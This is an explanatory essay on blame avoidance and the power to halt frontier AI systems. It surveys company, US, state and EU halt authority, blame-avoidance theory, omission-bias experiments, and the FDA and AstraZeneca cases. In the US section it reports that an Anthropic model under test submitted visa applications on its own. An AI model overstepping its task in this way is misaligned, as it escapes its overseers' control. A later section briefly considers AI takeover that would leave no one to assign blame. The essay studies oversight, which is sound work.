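# Blame Avoidance and the Power to Halt Frontier AI Systems

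## What a halt is, who may order one, and what blame avoidance means

Blame avoidance is the practice of arranging or presenting decisions so that blame for a bad outcome falls on someone else, or on no one. Political scientists have studied it since the 1980s, at first mainly in governments cutting welfare benefits and later in agencies involved in scandals and disasters. It is common wherever officials can be blamed both for using a power and for not using it. The power to stop a frontier AI system is a recent example. An unnecessary halt stops a harmless system and loses its benefits. A missed halt leaves a dangerous system running, and whoever let it run shares responsibility for the damage. In 2026, both AI companies and the US government stopped leading systems, and new public powers to do so came into force in the European Union.

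### Frontier AI systems and the ways to halt one

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the service through which people use it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model can therefore drop out of the class without changing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead in building frontier models, according to the same analysis. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also work at the frontier, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

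A halt is a decision that stops or holds back such a system. A company can refuse to release a model it has built, limit access to chosen users, withdraw a model already in use, or pause the training or testing of an unfinished one. Governments can sometimes force the same results. The four kinds of halt hurt different people, which strongly affects who complains afterwards.

When a company decides not to release a model, it bears most of the cost, because it has paid for the training and gets no sales. Would-be users also lose out, but they never had the model, and few will know what they are missing. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026.

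The burden of restricted access falls on everyone who is excluded, and they can see that others have been given access. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model reportedly able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, the company gave access to a handful of critical-infrastructure providers, committed $100 million to help them repair their systems, and kept the model from general release. Within weeks, there were reports that unauthorised users had gained access.

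Withdrawal hurts people who already depend on the system. Businesses that have built products on it can calculate their losses, and they know whom to complain to. US export controls forced Anthropic to make such a withdrawal in June 2026. A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the trained parameters that hold what it has learned, because anyone can keep a copy that neither the developer nor a government can recall. DeepSeek published its weights in January 2025.

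A pause in training takes nothing away from current users. The company bears the cost first, and customers later wait longer for new models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, an article on the changes OpenAI made around its own training pause, reports that the new safety monitoring uses 20% more computing during development. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass this cost directly to customers. eWeek still expected thinner margins and slower releases for businesses that build on OpenAI's models.

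### Who could order a halt at the end of 2026

Halt authority is a person's or body's recognised power to order a halt. An override is a superior's power to reverse or prevent a halt. The table lists the main holders of halt authority at the end of 2026, along with some public bodies that readers might expect to have it but that do not.

| Holder | Power to halt | Trigger | Who can override |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
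| Company executives | All four kinds: refuse release, restrict access, withdraw, pause training or testing | The company's own assessment of risk | The company's board |
| Company boards and trusts | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release; Anthropic's trust elects most of the directors and acts through them | The directors' own judgement | For a committee, presumably the full board |
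| US Commerce Department | Export controls that cut off access to a model | A national-security judgement, with no published threshold for AI models | The President; Congress by passing a law; possibly the courts |
| White House Super Intelligence Force | None; it tells companies to report and correct incidents | An incident at a company | No halt to override; the companies decide |
| California (SB 53) | None; companies must disclose | None | No halt to override |
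| New York (RAISE Act) | None; disclosure duties start in January 2027 | None | No halt to override |
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model; order urgent measures that keep a model off the market | Necessity, or an urgent risk of serious damage together with an apparent breach of the AI Act | The EU's courts |

Executives have by far the widest authority, and no public body in the table has a clear power to pause training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, before the company's autumn overhaul, shows how one company tied its authority to evidence. OpenAI tests a model against tiers of danger before deployment. In the top tier for cyber offence, for instance, a model with tools can find and build working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. When staff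 cannot rule out that a model has reached a tier, they have sometimes treated it as if it had. They then estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. If that risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards have reduced it.

This is close to an automatic trigger, a rule that causes a halt when a stated condition is met, without a fresh decision. It is not fully automatic because whether a model has crossed a threshold remains a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on that judgment. The framework's deployment rule does not say who makes the final judgment, and it refers readers to an appendix of OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework for more on how the company governs deployment.

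Executives answer to boards, and in some companies other bodies have a say over the board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the company's Safety and Security Committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval that extends to halting releases. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct control, through its power to elect a majority of the directors.

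#### The US federal government

The federal position is hard to state because the government's actions in 2026 did not match its written policy. In an executive order of 2 June, President Donald Trump disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. In August officials reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier developers and declined to publish it.

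The Center for American Progress concludes from this sequence that the President runs what amounts to a licensing system without explicit authority from Congress. The centre is a political opponent of the administration and its analysis calls for legislation, but the sequence is on the public record. The centre concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and objects to the lack of public rules. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review, and it counts bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts.

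The informal request is the most interesting case for the study of blame because each side can later say that the other decided. An export-control order at least has an issuing department and a date, but when a company "voluntarily" accepts a request, there is no order to appeal.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies agreed to put "robust internal controls" in place, have an independent outside auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The text adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" later. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no mechanism to enforce it, according to Duball's *White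 House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Congress was at an impasse over its own legislation.

The accord at first had no dates. The companies agreed on them in early December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The auditor and the committee can find fault, but the terms made public give them no power to stop a model, so that decision stays with the executives.

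A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees all this. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and its name uses the administration's term for AI. In October, after an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, the task force told companies to report rogue behaviour and correct it at once. Its leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over the firms. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force started a 120-day period for settling how government should handle the technology and agreed to commission a report on AI risk, but it discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The government has told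 companies that they must answer for their systems, but it has not said publicly when it would step in itself.

#### California and New York

Two states have binding laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act became law in March 2026 and takes effect in January 2027. Both require companies to disclose what their frontier models can do. Neither lets a regulator halt a deployment or demand particular safeguards, as Just Security points out. SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophe at 50 deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage, but a company whose model might cross it has to report on its precautions, not stop.

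The California law produces documents like OpenAI's framework, which the company wrote partly to comply with the law and which uses nearly the same figures of 50 deaths and a billion dollars. The public learns under what conditions the company says it would refuse to release a model, but the company still decides whether those conditions hold.

California had earlier come close to enacting a stronger law, SB 1047, which would have made developers build a "kill switch" into their models and let the state's attorney general sue over catastrophic harm. Critics objected that requiring developers to be able to shut down a model after release would stifle open-source development, since nobody can shut down a model once its weights are published. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Just Security proposes giving a regulator a narrower power to test a finished model and keep it off the market,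 but not to interfere with training.

#### The European Union

The EU has the clearest public halt authority. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, may "where necessary and appropriate" request that a provider of a general-purpose AI model comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (European Commission, *Article 93*, current as of 27 July 2026). These powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

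Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a request. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would exceed 9 billion euros. According to Christoph, the AI Office first asks for documents (Article 91). If they do not suffice, it evaluates the model itself or appoints experts to do so (Article 92). It turns to the measures in Article 93 only after that.

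In July, the European Commission added procedural detail in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Evaluators may get access to a model's weights and the machines that run it, with every level of access the provider's own employees have and possibly more. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access to the model. Article 5(3) is more important for halts because it allows the Commission to act before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds *prima facie* (at first sight) that the provider has infringed the Act and the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act covers.

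That last condition leaves a gap, because a model could be dangerous even if its provider has broken no rule. The rules are also loose. Just Security objects that neither the Act nor its code of practice specifies how far a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. The power to restrict, withdraw or recall also concerns the market, so it does not clearly cover a model still in training or one that a company uses only internally.

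Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes an estimate that only about 35 people at the AI Office work on enforcement. A Commission official told the outlet that the office has 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget.

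Article 93 also lets the AI Office open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests a measure. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with the settlements that companies reach in EU competition cases, and he thinks it could work well if early dialogues produce firm commitments. The procedure is sensible for many failings, but it also suits an official who fears both halting a system wrongly and wrongly failing to halt one, because the official can close the case by accepting a commitment instead of ordering a halt.

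### What blame avoidance means

The political scientist R. Kent Weaver shaped the modern study of blame avoidance with *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986). Earlier work had mostly described politicians as seeking credit by doing popular things and making sure voters notice, but Weaver argued that they are often more anxious to avoid blame. He attributed this to negativity bias, the tendency to react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size. Those who lose from a decision are therefore more likely to notice it and act on it than those who gain. An official who helps a thousand people a little and hurts a hundred people by the same amount each may lose more support than they gain. Weaver wrote that "those who fail to avoid blame are likely to find themselves unemployed", so officials have to protect themselves before they pursue other aims.

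Negativity bias suggests that withdrawing a model should cause more anger than refusing to release it, even though both leave people without it, because only withdrawal takes something away. It also suggests that nobody will get much thanks for a halt that prevents a disaster.

Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, later sorted the ways of avoiding blame into three families, most fully in *The Blame Game* (2011). He started from the idea that blame requires people to see a harm as avoidable and to see someone as responsible for it, so removing either perception removes the blame.

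Hood's presentational strategies are meant to change how people see the harm. Officials argue that the decision was right or the damage is small, change the subject, or keep quiet until attention moves on. A company that held back a model out of fear might announce a delay for "further polishing".

His agency strategies allocate powers and duties to influence who seems responsible. Several designs for halt authority fit this category. An arm's-length body is an agency, board, trust or committee that makes decisions separately from those who set it up. A sacrificial appointee is a named official whom superiors can dismiss to protect themselves. Under diffused sign-off, so many people approve a decision that none of them is clearly responsible for it. A veto, the power of one person to stop a decision that others support, has the opposite effect because it makes the responsible person easy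 to identify.

Policy strategies, as Hood called them, are ways of working that officials choose to reduce their exposure to blame. Officials may follow a written protocol to the letter, do what everyone else in the field does, or give up the risky activity. The classic case from welfare politics is indexation, in which pensions rise with prices under a formula, so no minister has to decide each year's figure. An automatic trigger for halting an AI system works the same way.

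The families overlap in practice. A company that sets up an outside safety panel moves responsibility, and it usually also publicises the panel, which is a form of presentation.

Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, also distinguish blame avoidance by timing. Some takes place out of public view before anything has gone wrong, and the rest takes place in public afterwards, when an official has to fight off accusers. Hinterleitner and Sager treat these as successive stages, each with its own probability. Let *p* be the probability that an event becomes a public controversy, and *q* the probability that the controversy then harms the official, for example through the loss of a job or reputation. The probability that the event leads to such harm is *p* × *q*.

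A hypothetical example shows why the early stage matters. If *p* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.5, the official has a 15% chance of being blamed. If the official sets up an expert committee in advance, and its presence cuts *q* to 0.2, the chance falls to 6%. Once the controversy has broken out, the chance is simply *q*: 50% without the committee and 20% with it. By then it is too late to create a committee that could plausibly have made the decision.

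Halt authority is designed almost entirely in the early stage, since arm's-length bodies, diffused sign-off and automatic triggers have to be in place before a system causes harm. The sacrificial appointee belongs to both stages, because superiors create the post before the harm and dismiss its occupant afterwards. Hinterleitner and Sager list research on arm's-length bodies under the early stage and research on cabinet officials as "lightning rods" under the later one.

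The paper also explains why officials do not delegate everything. An official needs enough information to see trouble coming and enough formal authority to pass the decision on, and subordinates may refuse to take it. An official who gives away a decision also gives away the credit if it turns out well. According to the paper, arrangements for spreading blame should therefore be most common in fields where failure is likely and public anger is strong. Frontier AI looks like such a field. But the paper is conceptual. It proposes lines of research and does not measure how much blame any of these arrangements removes.

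### Telling blame avoidance from other reasons to delegate

Leaders may hand over a decision for good reasons that have nothing to do with blame, so not every safety committee is a blame shield. Judging whether a model can build a biological weapon takes expertise that a chief executive or a commissioner lacks. When an incident calls for action within minutes, an engineer on duty needs the authority to act without waiting for a board to meet. Executives whose pay depends on a launch may judge its risks badly, and some of them know this and want an independent body that can stop them.

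These reasons and blame avoidance often favor the same structure. Hinterleitner and Sager give the example of officials who rely on expert commissions to back up their decisions on early release for dangerous prisoners. The commission probably knows more about reoffending than the official does, but the official can also blame it if a released prisoner attacks someone. The commission's existence alone doesn't show which of these advantages the official had in mind. A structure that shifts blame may therefore have been built for another purpose.

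A better test is whether the designers would choose the same arrangement if they could not shift blame. To apply it to a company, one would assume that the public will hold the founders responsible for every unnecessary halt and every missed one, however the company is organised, and then ask which features of the arrangement the founders would still want.

An outside safety panel might have its own engineers, see test results as soon as the company does, be able to stop a release the same day, and publish its reasons. Founders who would be blamed anyway would have good reason to fund such a panel, since it lowers the chance of a disaster. Another panel might meet after the executives have announced a launch date, read a summary, and give advice that nobody has to follow, with its members' names on the approval. Founders who could not shift blame would get very little from this second panel,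 because it mainly supplies names.

The EU's use of outside experts does fairly well on this test. An institution that could not shift blame would still want their knowledge. The European Commission must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The experts evaluate the model, to which they can get deep access, and the Commission itself makes the request or the order.

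The White House accord is harder to judge. A government or company that expected to carry all the blame would presumably care when the audits finish and what happens after a bad one, and the published commitments cover neither. That counts against the accord, but there is an innocent explanation. The accord is barely two months old and may be only a first step. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start" when he signed, Duball reports. If after a year or two it still sets no dates for finishing audits and no consequences for failing one, that explanation will be much weaker.

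The test has limits. It concerns a situation that never arises, and designers seldom write down their motives, which are usually mixed. Designers also act on their beliefs about blame, which may be wrong, so a shield they build may not work. A good motive does not guarantee a good result either. A company can appoint a safety panel purely for its expertise, and the panel may still be reluctant to order halts because its members realize that they will now take the blame.

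## Unnecessary halts, missed halts and the blame for each

The argument that blame avoidance leaves halts unused has four steps:

1. Holders of halt authority weigh the blame they expect.
2. An unnecessary halt is visible at once, and people trace it to whoever ordered it.
3. Blame for a missed halt comes late, if at all, and falls on many people.
4. Holders therefore wait for more evidence of danger than the public interest requires.

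The fourth step depends on how much of the blame for each mistake falls on the holder. In some fields, officials seem to expect more blame for allowing something harmful than for stopping something useful, and the same reasoning makes them too quick to halt.

### How much evidence a holder waits for

Let *p* be the probability that a system is dangerous, *F* the blame a holder expects for an unnecessary halt, and *M* the blame for a missed one. Assume for now that the holder cares only about blame and that nobody blames a correct decision. The expected blame is (1 − *p*) × *F* for halting and *p* × *M* for letting the system run, so halting carries less expected blame when *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*).

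The same formula gives the right threshold for the public if society's losses replace the holder's blame. Suppose society loses 1 unit from an unnecessary halt and 19 from a missed one. A halt is then better for the public whenever the chance of danger is above 1/20, or 5%. A holder whose blame matched those losses would use the same threshold.

Suppose investigators trace a missed halt to the decision only a quarter of the time, and five people then share the blame equally. *M* falls from 19 to 19 × ¼ × ⅕ = 0.95, and the holder's threshold rises to about 51%.

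| Situation | *F* | *M* | Holder halts above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blame matches the real costs | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| A quarter of missed halts traced, blame split five ways | 1 | 0.95 | 51% |
| Little blame for an unnecessary halt, full blame for a missed one | 0.2 | 19 | 1% |

When a system has between a 5% and 51% chance of being dangerous, the holder in the second row leaves it running, though the public would want it stopped. Measured in odds, that holder needs evidence 20 times as strong as the public would. If each failed safety test triples the odds that a system is dangerous, the holder waits for about three more failures than the public would, and the system may be in use in the meantime. The holder in the third row stops systems with only a 1% to 5% chance of being dangerous, which the public would want left running.

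Few people care only about blame, and a modest concern for the public changes the result a lot. A holder who weighs society's losses and the diluted blame in the second row equally would halt at about 9%.

The assumption that nobody blames a correct halt errs in the other direction. A successful halt prevents the harm that would have proved it right, so critics may treat it like an unnecessary one. If they blame every halt equally, the holder halts only when *p* exceeds *F*/*M*. With *M* at 0.95, that threshold is above 100%, so the holder never halts. Later tests that confirm the danger would reduce the blame, so the holder has a selfish reason to keep studying a model after halting it.

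### Choosing inaction to avoid punishment

There is experimental evidence that people respond to expected blame by doing nothing. In *The Omission Strategy*, DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) paired strangers online and gave one, the owner, a dollar. The other, the taker, had 15 seconds to take either 10 or 90 cents of it. If the time ran out, the taker got 85 cents and the owner got nothing, so both were worse off than if the taker had taken 90 cents.

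When nobody could punish them, 28% of takers let the time run out, compared with 51% when a third person could deduct up to 30 cents from their earnings. In a second experiment, which added the option of an even split, the share rose from 21% without the threat of punishment to 49% with it.

The tactic worked in the first experiment. Punishers deducted an average of 20.8 cents from takers who took 90 cents and 14.4 cents from those who got 85 cents by letting the timer run out, so the passive takers ended up with slightly more. DeScioli and colleagues then ran a version in which takers had to actively choose the 85-cent outcome. Punishers deducted 29.9 cents for that choice, and only 15% of takers made it even when they faced punishment. Since the outcome was identical, punishers had been more lenient in the first experiment because the takers were passive.

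An executive who lets a launch date arrive without objecting resembles the taker who watches the clock. But the takers were strangers with less than a dollar at stake and no duty to protect anyone. The experiments support the first step of the argument but don't show how strongly blame affects someone whose job is to prevent harm.

### Omission bias

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful failures to act. It matters for halts because a missed halt is usually an omission.

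*Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes early experiments, including one from 1991 in which a tennis player named John knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the house salad dressing. In one ending John recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing when his opponent is about to order it. Ten of 33 participants thought John behaved worse when he recommended it, and none thought silence was worse. The other 23 saw no difference, so most participants did not show omission bias even in this classic demonstration.

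In a 1990 experiment, participants imagined a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. They gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Anyone who only wanted the child to survive should have accepted any rate below 10 in 10,000. Most participants answered well below 9, averaging about 5, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine at all. This bias against vaccinating shrank sharply when the researchers specified that the children killed by the vaccine would have died of flu anyway.

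Critics, notably the psychologists Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb, doubted that these results showed a general bias. Parents may have fixed beliefs about vaccines, and stating a maximum tolerable death rate is harder than answering yes or no. Another concern was that the effect appeared only when participants could compare both versions of a story.

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, addressed the last concern by showing each of 313 participants only one version of the tennis story. They did the same with a story about a witness who either lies to the police about a car accident or stays silent. They published their plan before collecting data. Participants still judged the harmful act more immoral than the omission, by 0.45 standard deviations in the first story and 0.47 in the second. These differences are moderate. Roughly 62% of the time,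 a randomly chosen participant who read about the act would give a harsher rating than one who read about the omission.

Contrary to prediction, Jamison and colleagues found that participants expected more regret from the character who had done nothing. Many psychologists had explained omission bias partly by the theory that people regret harmful actions more than harmful inaction.

The meta-analysis *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 49 effects from 21 samples and found an average omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for people's own decisions. There were some signs of publication bias, but the effect remained after most corrections for it. Omission bias is probably real but moderate, and would not by itself cut *M* from 19 to 0.95.

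Inaction also seems to protect bystanders from blame better than it protects people with a duty to act. Haidt and Baron (1996), in *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, varied whether the person who caused harm and the victim were, for example, friends or strangers. Participants' judgments of acts and omissions differed more when the role carried little responsibility. When it carried more, they seemed to focus on the outcome. An engineer in another department who noticed a danger and said nothing might therefore receive little blame, while the executive with formal halt authority would receive more.

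Responsibility for others may also change what people choose. Scientific American describes an online study in which 2,400 participants imagined a flu with a 10% chance of being fatal and a vaccine with a 5% chance. Those deciding as a parent, a doctor or a medical director were all more likely to choose the vaccine than those deciding for themselves. Participants could not be sued or dismissed for their choices, so the study shows the effect of a role without the usual blame.

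Whether halting or releasing a model counts as the omission depends on the default. If a company releases models on schedule unless somebody objects, halting is the act, and omission bias discourages it. If each release requires a signature, releasing is the act. The person with the power to halt can then do so by not signing, which omission bias makes easier.

### Drug approval and the blame for saying yes

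The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works under the second kind of procedure, because companies need its approval before they can sell a new drug. Its critics have long argued that fear of blame makes its officials too cautious.

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* compares two errors. If the agency approves a harmful drug, journalists can find the victims and put them on television. If it holds back a good drug, people die whom it would have saved, but nobody can identify them. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) calls these deaths "an invisible graveyard". The manufacturer knows about the delay, but according to the Cato Institute's *FDA's Dr. Nos*, companies hesitate to antagonise the agency or alarm investors by complaining.

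Remarks by two former FDA commissioners give the argument some support. Alexander Schmidt said in 1974 that he could not find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency's failure to approve a drug, according to *The Food and Drug Administrations* (2018). Frank Young called the agency "a slow-moving target that bleeds profusely when hit", according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Danger of Too Much Caution*.

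Most of these writers oppose heavy regulation in general, and an incentive to delay doesn't prove that officials act on it. But the argument also has academic defenders. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014), who work on the economics of risk, argue that behavioural biases interfere with how the agency balances risks and benefits.

In *The FDA's new clothes*, Light and Lexchin argue the opposite, that the agency fails to keep harmful and ineffective drugs off the market. They point to the painkiller Vioxx, which caused serious heart problems. In the early 2000s, evidence emerged that the FDA had downplayed or ignored signs of this harm, and a crisis of public trust followed. Both views could be right. An agency with poor information can be slow to approve good drugs and still let bad ones through, because its approval threshold only determines how it trades one error against the other.

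The Vioxx case also qualifies the claim that people hardly blame a missed halt, since they did eventually blame the regulator. People tend to judge a decision by its result, even when the decision-maker could not have foreseen it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues confirmed this outcome bias in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, which repeated a 1988 experiment with 692 participants instead of 20. After a disaster, a decision to keep an AI system running might look reckless even if it was reasonable on the evidence. This would raise *M*, provided that investigators can connect the disaster to the decision. That is easier when a model under test breaks into a hospital's computers than when criminals do so with help from several models.

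A public body that approved AI models before release might be too cautious, as critics say the FDA is. The people who lose from a refusal would be as hard to identify as the patients who never receive a drug, and the body, unlike a company, would lose no sales.

### The AstraZeneca suspensions of March 2021

In March 2021 many European governments suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of unusual blood clots. Germany did so on 15 March, and Italy, France and Spain followed later that day, according to DW's *Germany suspends use of AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021).

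*Information and vaccine hesitancy* lists 17 EU member states that had suspended the vaccine by 16 March. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, cover the European Economic Area, which also includes Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. They count 19 countries that paused between 10 and 16 March and later resumed, plus Denmark and Norway, which never resumed, for a total of 21 out of 30.

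The European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, had advised throughout that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and its *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) confirmed this on 18 March. About 20 million people in Britain and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine, and it had not raised their overall risk of clots. But the agency found a possible link to very rare clots combined with low platelet counts. It would have expected 1.35 cases of clots in the vessels that drain the brain among people under 50, and it had reports of 12. It saw no similar excess in older people. Most governments resumed vaccination the following week.

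*Europe's Vaccine Suspension May Be Driven as Much by Politics as Science* (Horowitz and Mueller, 2021) describes how the decision to suspend the AstraZeneca vaccine spread. Italy's prime minister had just told the public that there was no clear evidence against the vaccine. Then Germany's health minister called his Italian counterpart, Roberto Speranza, to say Germany was suspending it. Speranza warned the prime minister that Italy would face public pressure if it alone kept using a vaccine that the rest of Europe considered too dangerous. Nicola Magrini, the head of Italy's medicines regulator, called the choice "a political one", according to Prentis in *Italian regulator says AstraZeneca vaccine suspensions are 'political'*.

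This resembles the third row of the table. Once Germany had stopped, another government could stop with little risk of blame, because it was doing what its neighbours did. A government that carried on alone would have been blamed for every clot. Deaths from COVID-19 during the pause would be much harder to attribute to anyone. Omission bias also favoured stopping, since vaccinating people was the government's act and suspending the campaign meant doing less.

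It is less clear that the halts were unnecessary. In April the European Medicines Agency concluded that the product information should list the clots as a very rare side effect. It had reviewed 86 cases, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million recipients in Britain and the European Economic Area, according to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine*. The agency still judged that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. Twelve of the 28 countries that Jain and Lorgelly studied restricted the vaccine for younger people that month. The governments had reacted to a real danger, but the case for halting vaccination of older people, whom COVID-19 threatened most, was weak even at the time.

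The suspensions also test the claim that blame quickly follows a visible halt. Within two days, opposition leaders were calling for the dismissal of Germany's health minister, Jens Spahn, according to Business Recorder's *Political role under fire in European AstraZeneca vaccine suspensions*, though many Germans were already angry about his handling of the pandemic. But people can see a halt immediately without agreeing that it was unnecessary. In a poll published that same week, 54% of Germans supported the suspension and 39% thought it excessive.

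Jain and Lorgelly found no clear drop in vaccination in the countries that paused, although many experts had feared that a pause would destroy confidence in vaccines. They compared vaccination rates before and after the pause in countries that stopped and countries that didn't. Uptake of a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine was 0.52% lower in the countries that paused, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People in the other countries had heard the same news, so the comparison could miss a loss of confidence that affected all of Europe.

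An AI company could expect a similarly mild reaction if it stopped a model after a widely reported incident and its competitors did the same. A company that halts alone, before anything has gone wrong, can't defend its decision by pointing to an incident or to its competitors.

### Why a holder may prefer not to know

Evidence of danger helps someone with the power to halt an AI system make a better decision, but it also creates a record that others can use against them. Someone who ignored a written warning is much easier to blame than someone who never received one.

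To extend the earlier figures, suppose 10 of every 100 AI systems are dangerous. A free test would fail all 10, along with 10 of the 90 harmless systems. A holder who skips the test lets every system run, because a 10% chance of danger is below the 51% threshold. The expected blame per system is 10% × 0.95, or 0.095.

If the holder runs the test, 20 systems fail. Letting any of them run then becomes risky, because the failed test would lead investigators to the holder, who would bear the full blame of 19. So the holder halts all 20. Ten of these halts are unnecessary and bring blame of 1 each, an average of 0.1 across all 100 systems.

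The test raises the holder's expected blame slightly, from 0.095 to 0.1, but lowers the public's expected loss from 1.9 to 0.1. If critics also blame the holder for the ten correct halts, the holder's expected blame is 0.2, more than twice what it would be without the test.

A holder in this position doesn't need to destroy evidence when they can schedule a test after the launch, define its scope narrowly, or ask for warnings by phone instead of in writing. An unrecorded warning may suit the holder even better than complete ignorance, because it leaves time to pass the decision to someone else.

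This argument is mainly theoretical. The Vioxx case shows that a regulator can disregard signs of harm, but not that its officials did so to avoid blame. The numerical example suggests a remedy, which is to blame holders of the power to halt for failing to look for signs of harm. In its first version, any penalty above 0.005 for skipping the test would make testing the safer choice for the holder. If critics blame every halt, the penalty would have to exceed 0.105.

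### Harm that leaves no one to assign blame

People can be blamed for a disaster only if someone survives it, and usually only if there are still working courts, newspapers or elections. Some people fear that a future AI system could kill everyone or permanently take control from humans, in which case nobody could hold an inquiry into who should have stopped it.

If half of all missed halts ended this way, the diluted *M* of 0.95 would fall to 0.475, and the holder's threshold would rise from 51% to about 68%. If all of them did, *M* would be zero, and blame would never give the holder a reason to halt. But the more harm a missed halt does, the lower the public's threshold would be. If a missed halt did 999 times as much harm as an unnecessary one, the public would want a halt at a 0.1% chance of danger. Company law has a milder version of this problem because a firm cannot pay damages beyond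 what it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less as the possible harm grows.

The holder would die too, along with everyone the holder loves, which is a strong reason for caution apart from blame. But in the last example, a holder who gave the public's costs a weight of 1% and blame a weight of 99% would not halt until the risk reached about 9%. That is far better than never halting, but it is still about 90 times the public's threshold. A holder may also sincerely believe that the danger is close to zero, and the prospect of blame cannot correct that belief if the blame would never arrive.

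For harm on this scale, blame can only work before the harm occurs, for example when people blame a holder for ignoring a failed test or exceeding a stated limit. The EU's fines for refusing a request to withdraw a model can work this way, since they don't require anyone to have been hurt.

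## Does handing over a decision also hand over the blame? The experiments

Someone who expects blame whether they halt a system or let it run can try to leave the choice to someone else. Machiavelli advised princes to delegate unpopular measures and grant favours themselves, and Hood counts delegation among his agency strategies. Researchers have tested both halves of Machiavelli's advice. In laboratory games, people who hand over a decision escape most of the blame for it, but in surveys about public services and bank failures, politicians who delegate escape little or none.

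### Delegating an unfair choice

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into anonymous groups of four and gave each group 20 points, worth about $2.40 each. One player, the dictator, could split the points equally, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for the dictator and a second player (the delegate) and 1 each for the two recipients. The dictator could also hand the choice to the delegate, who then had to make it.

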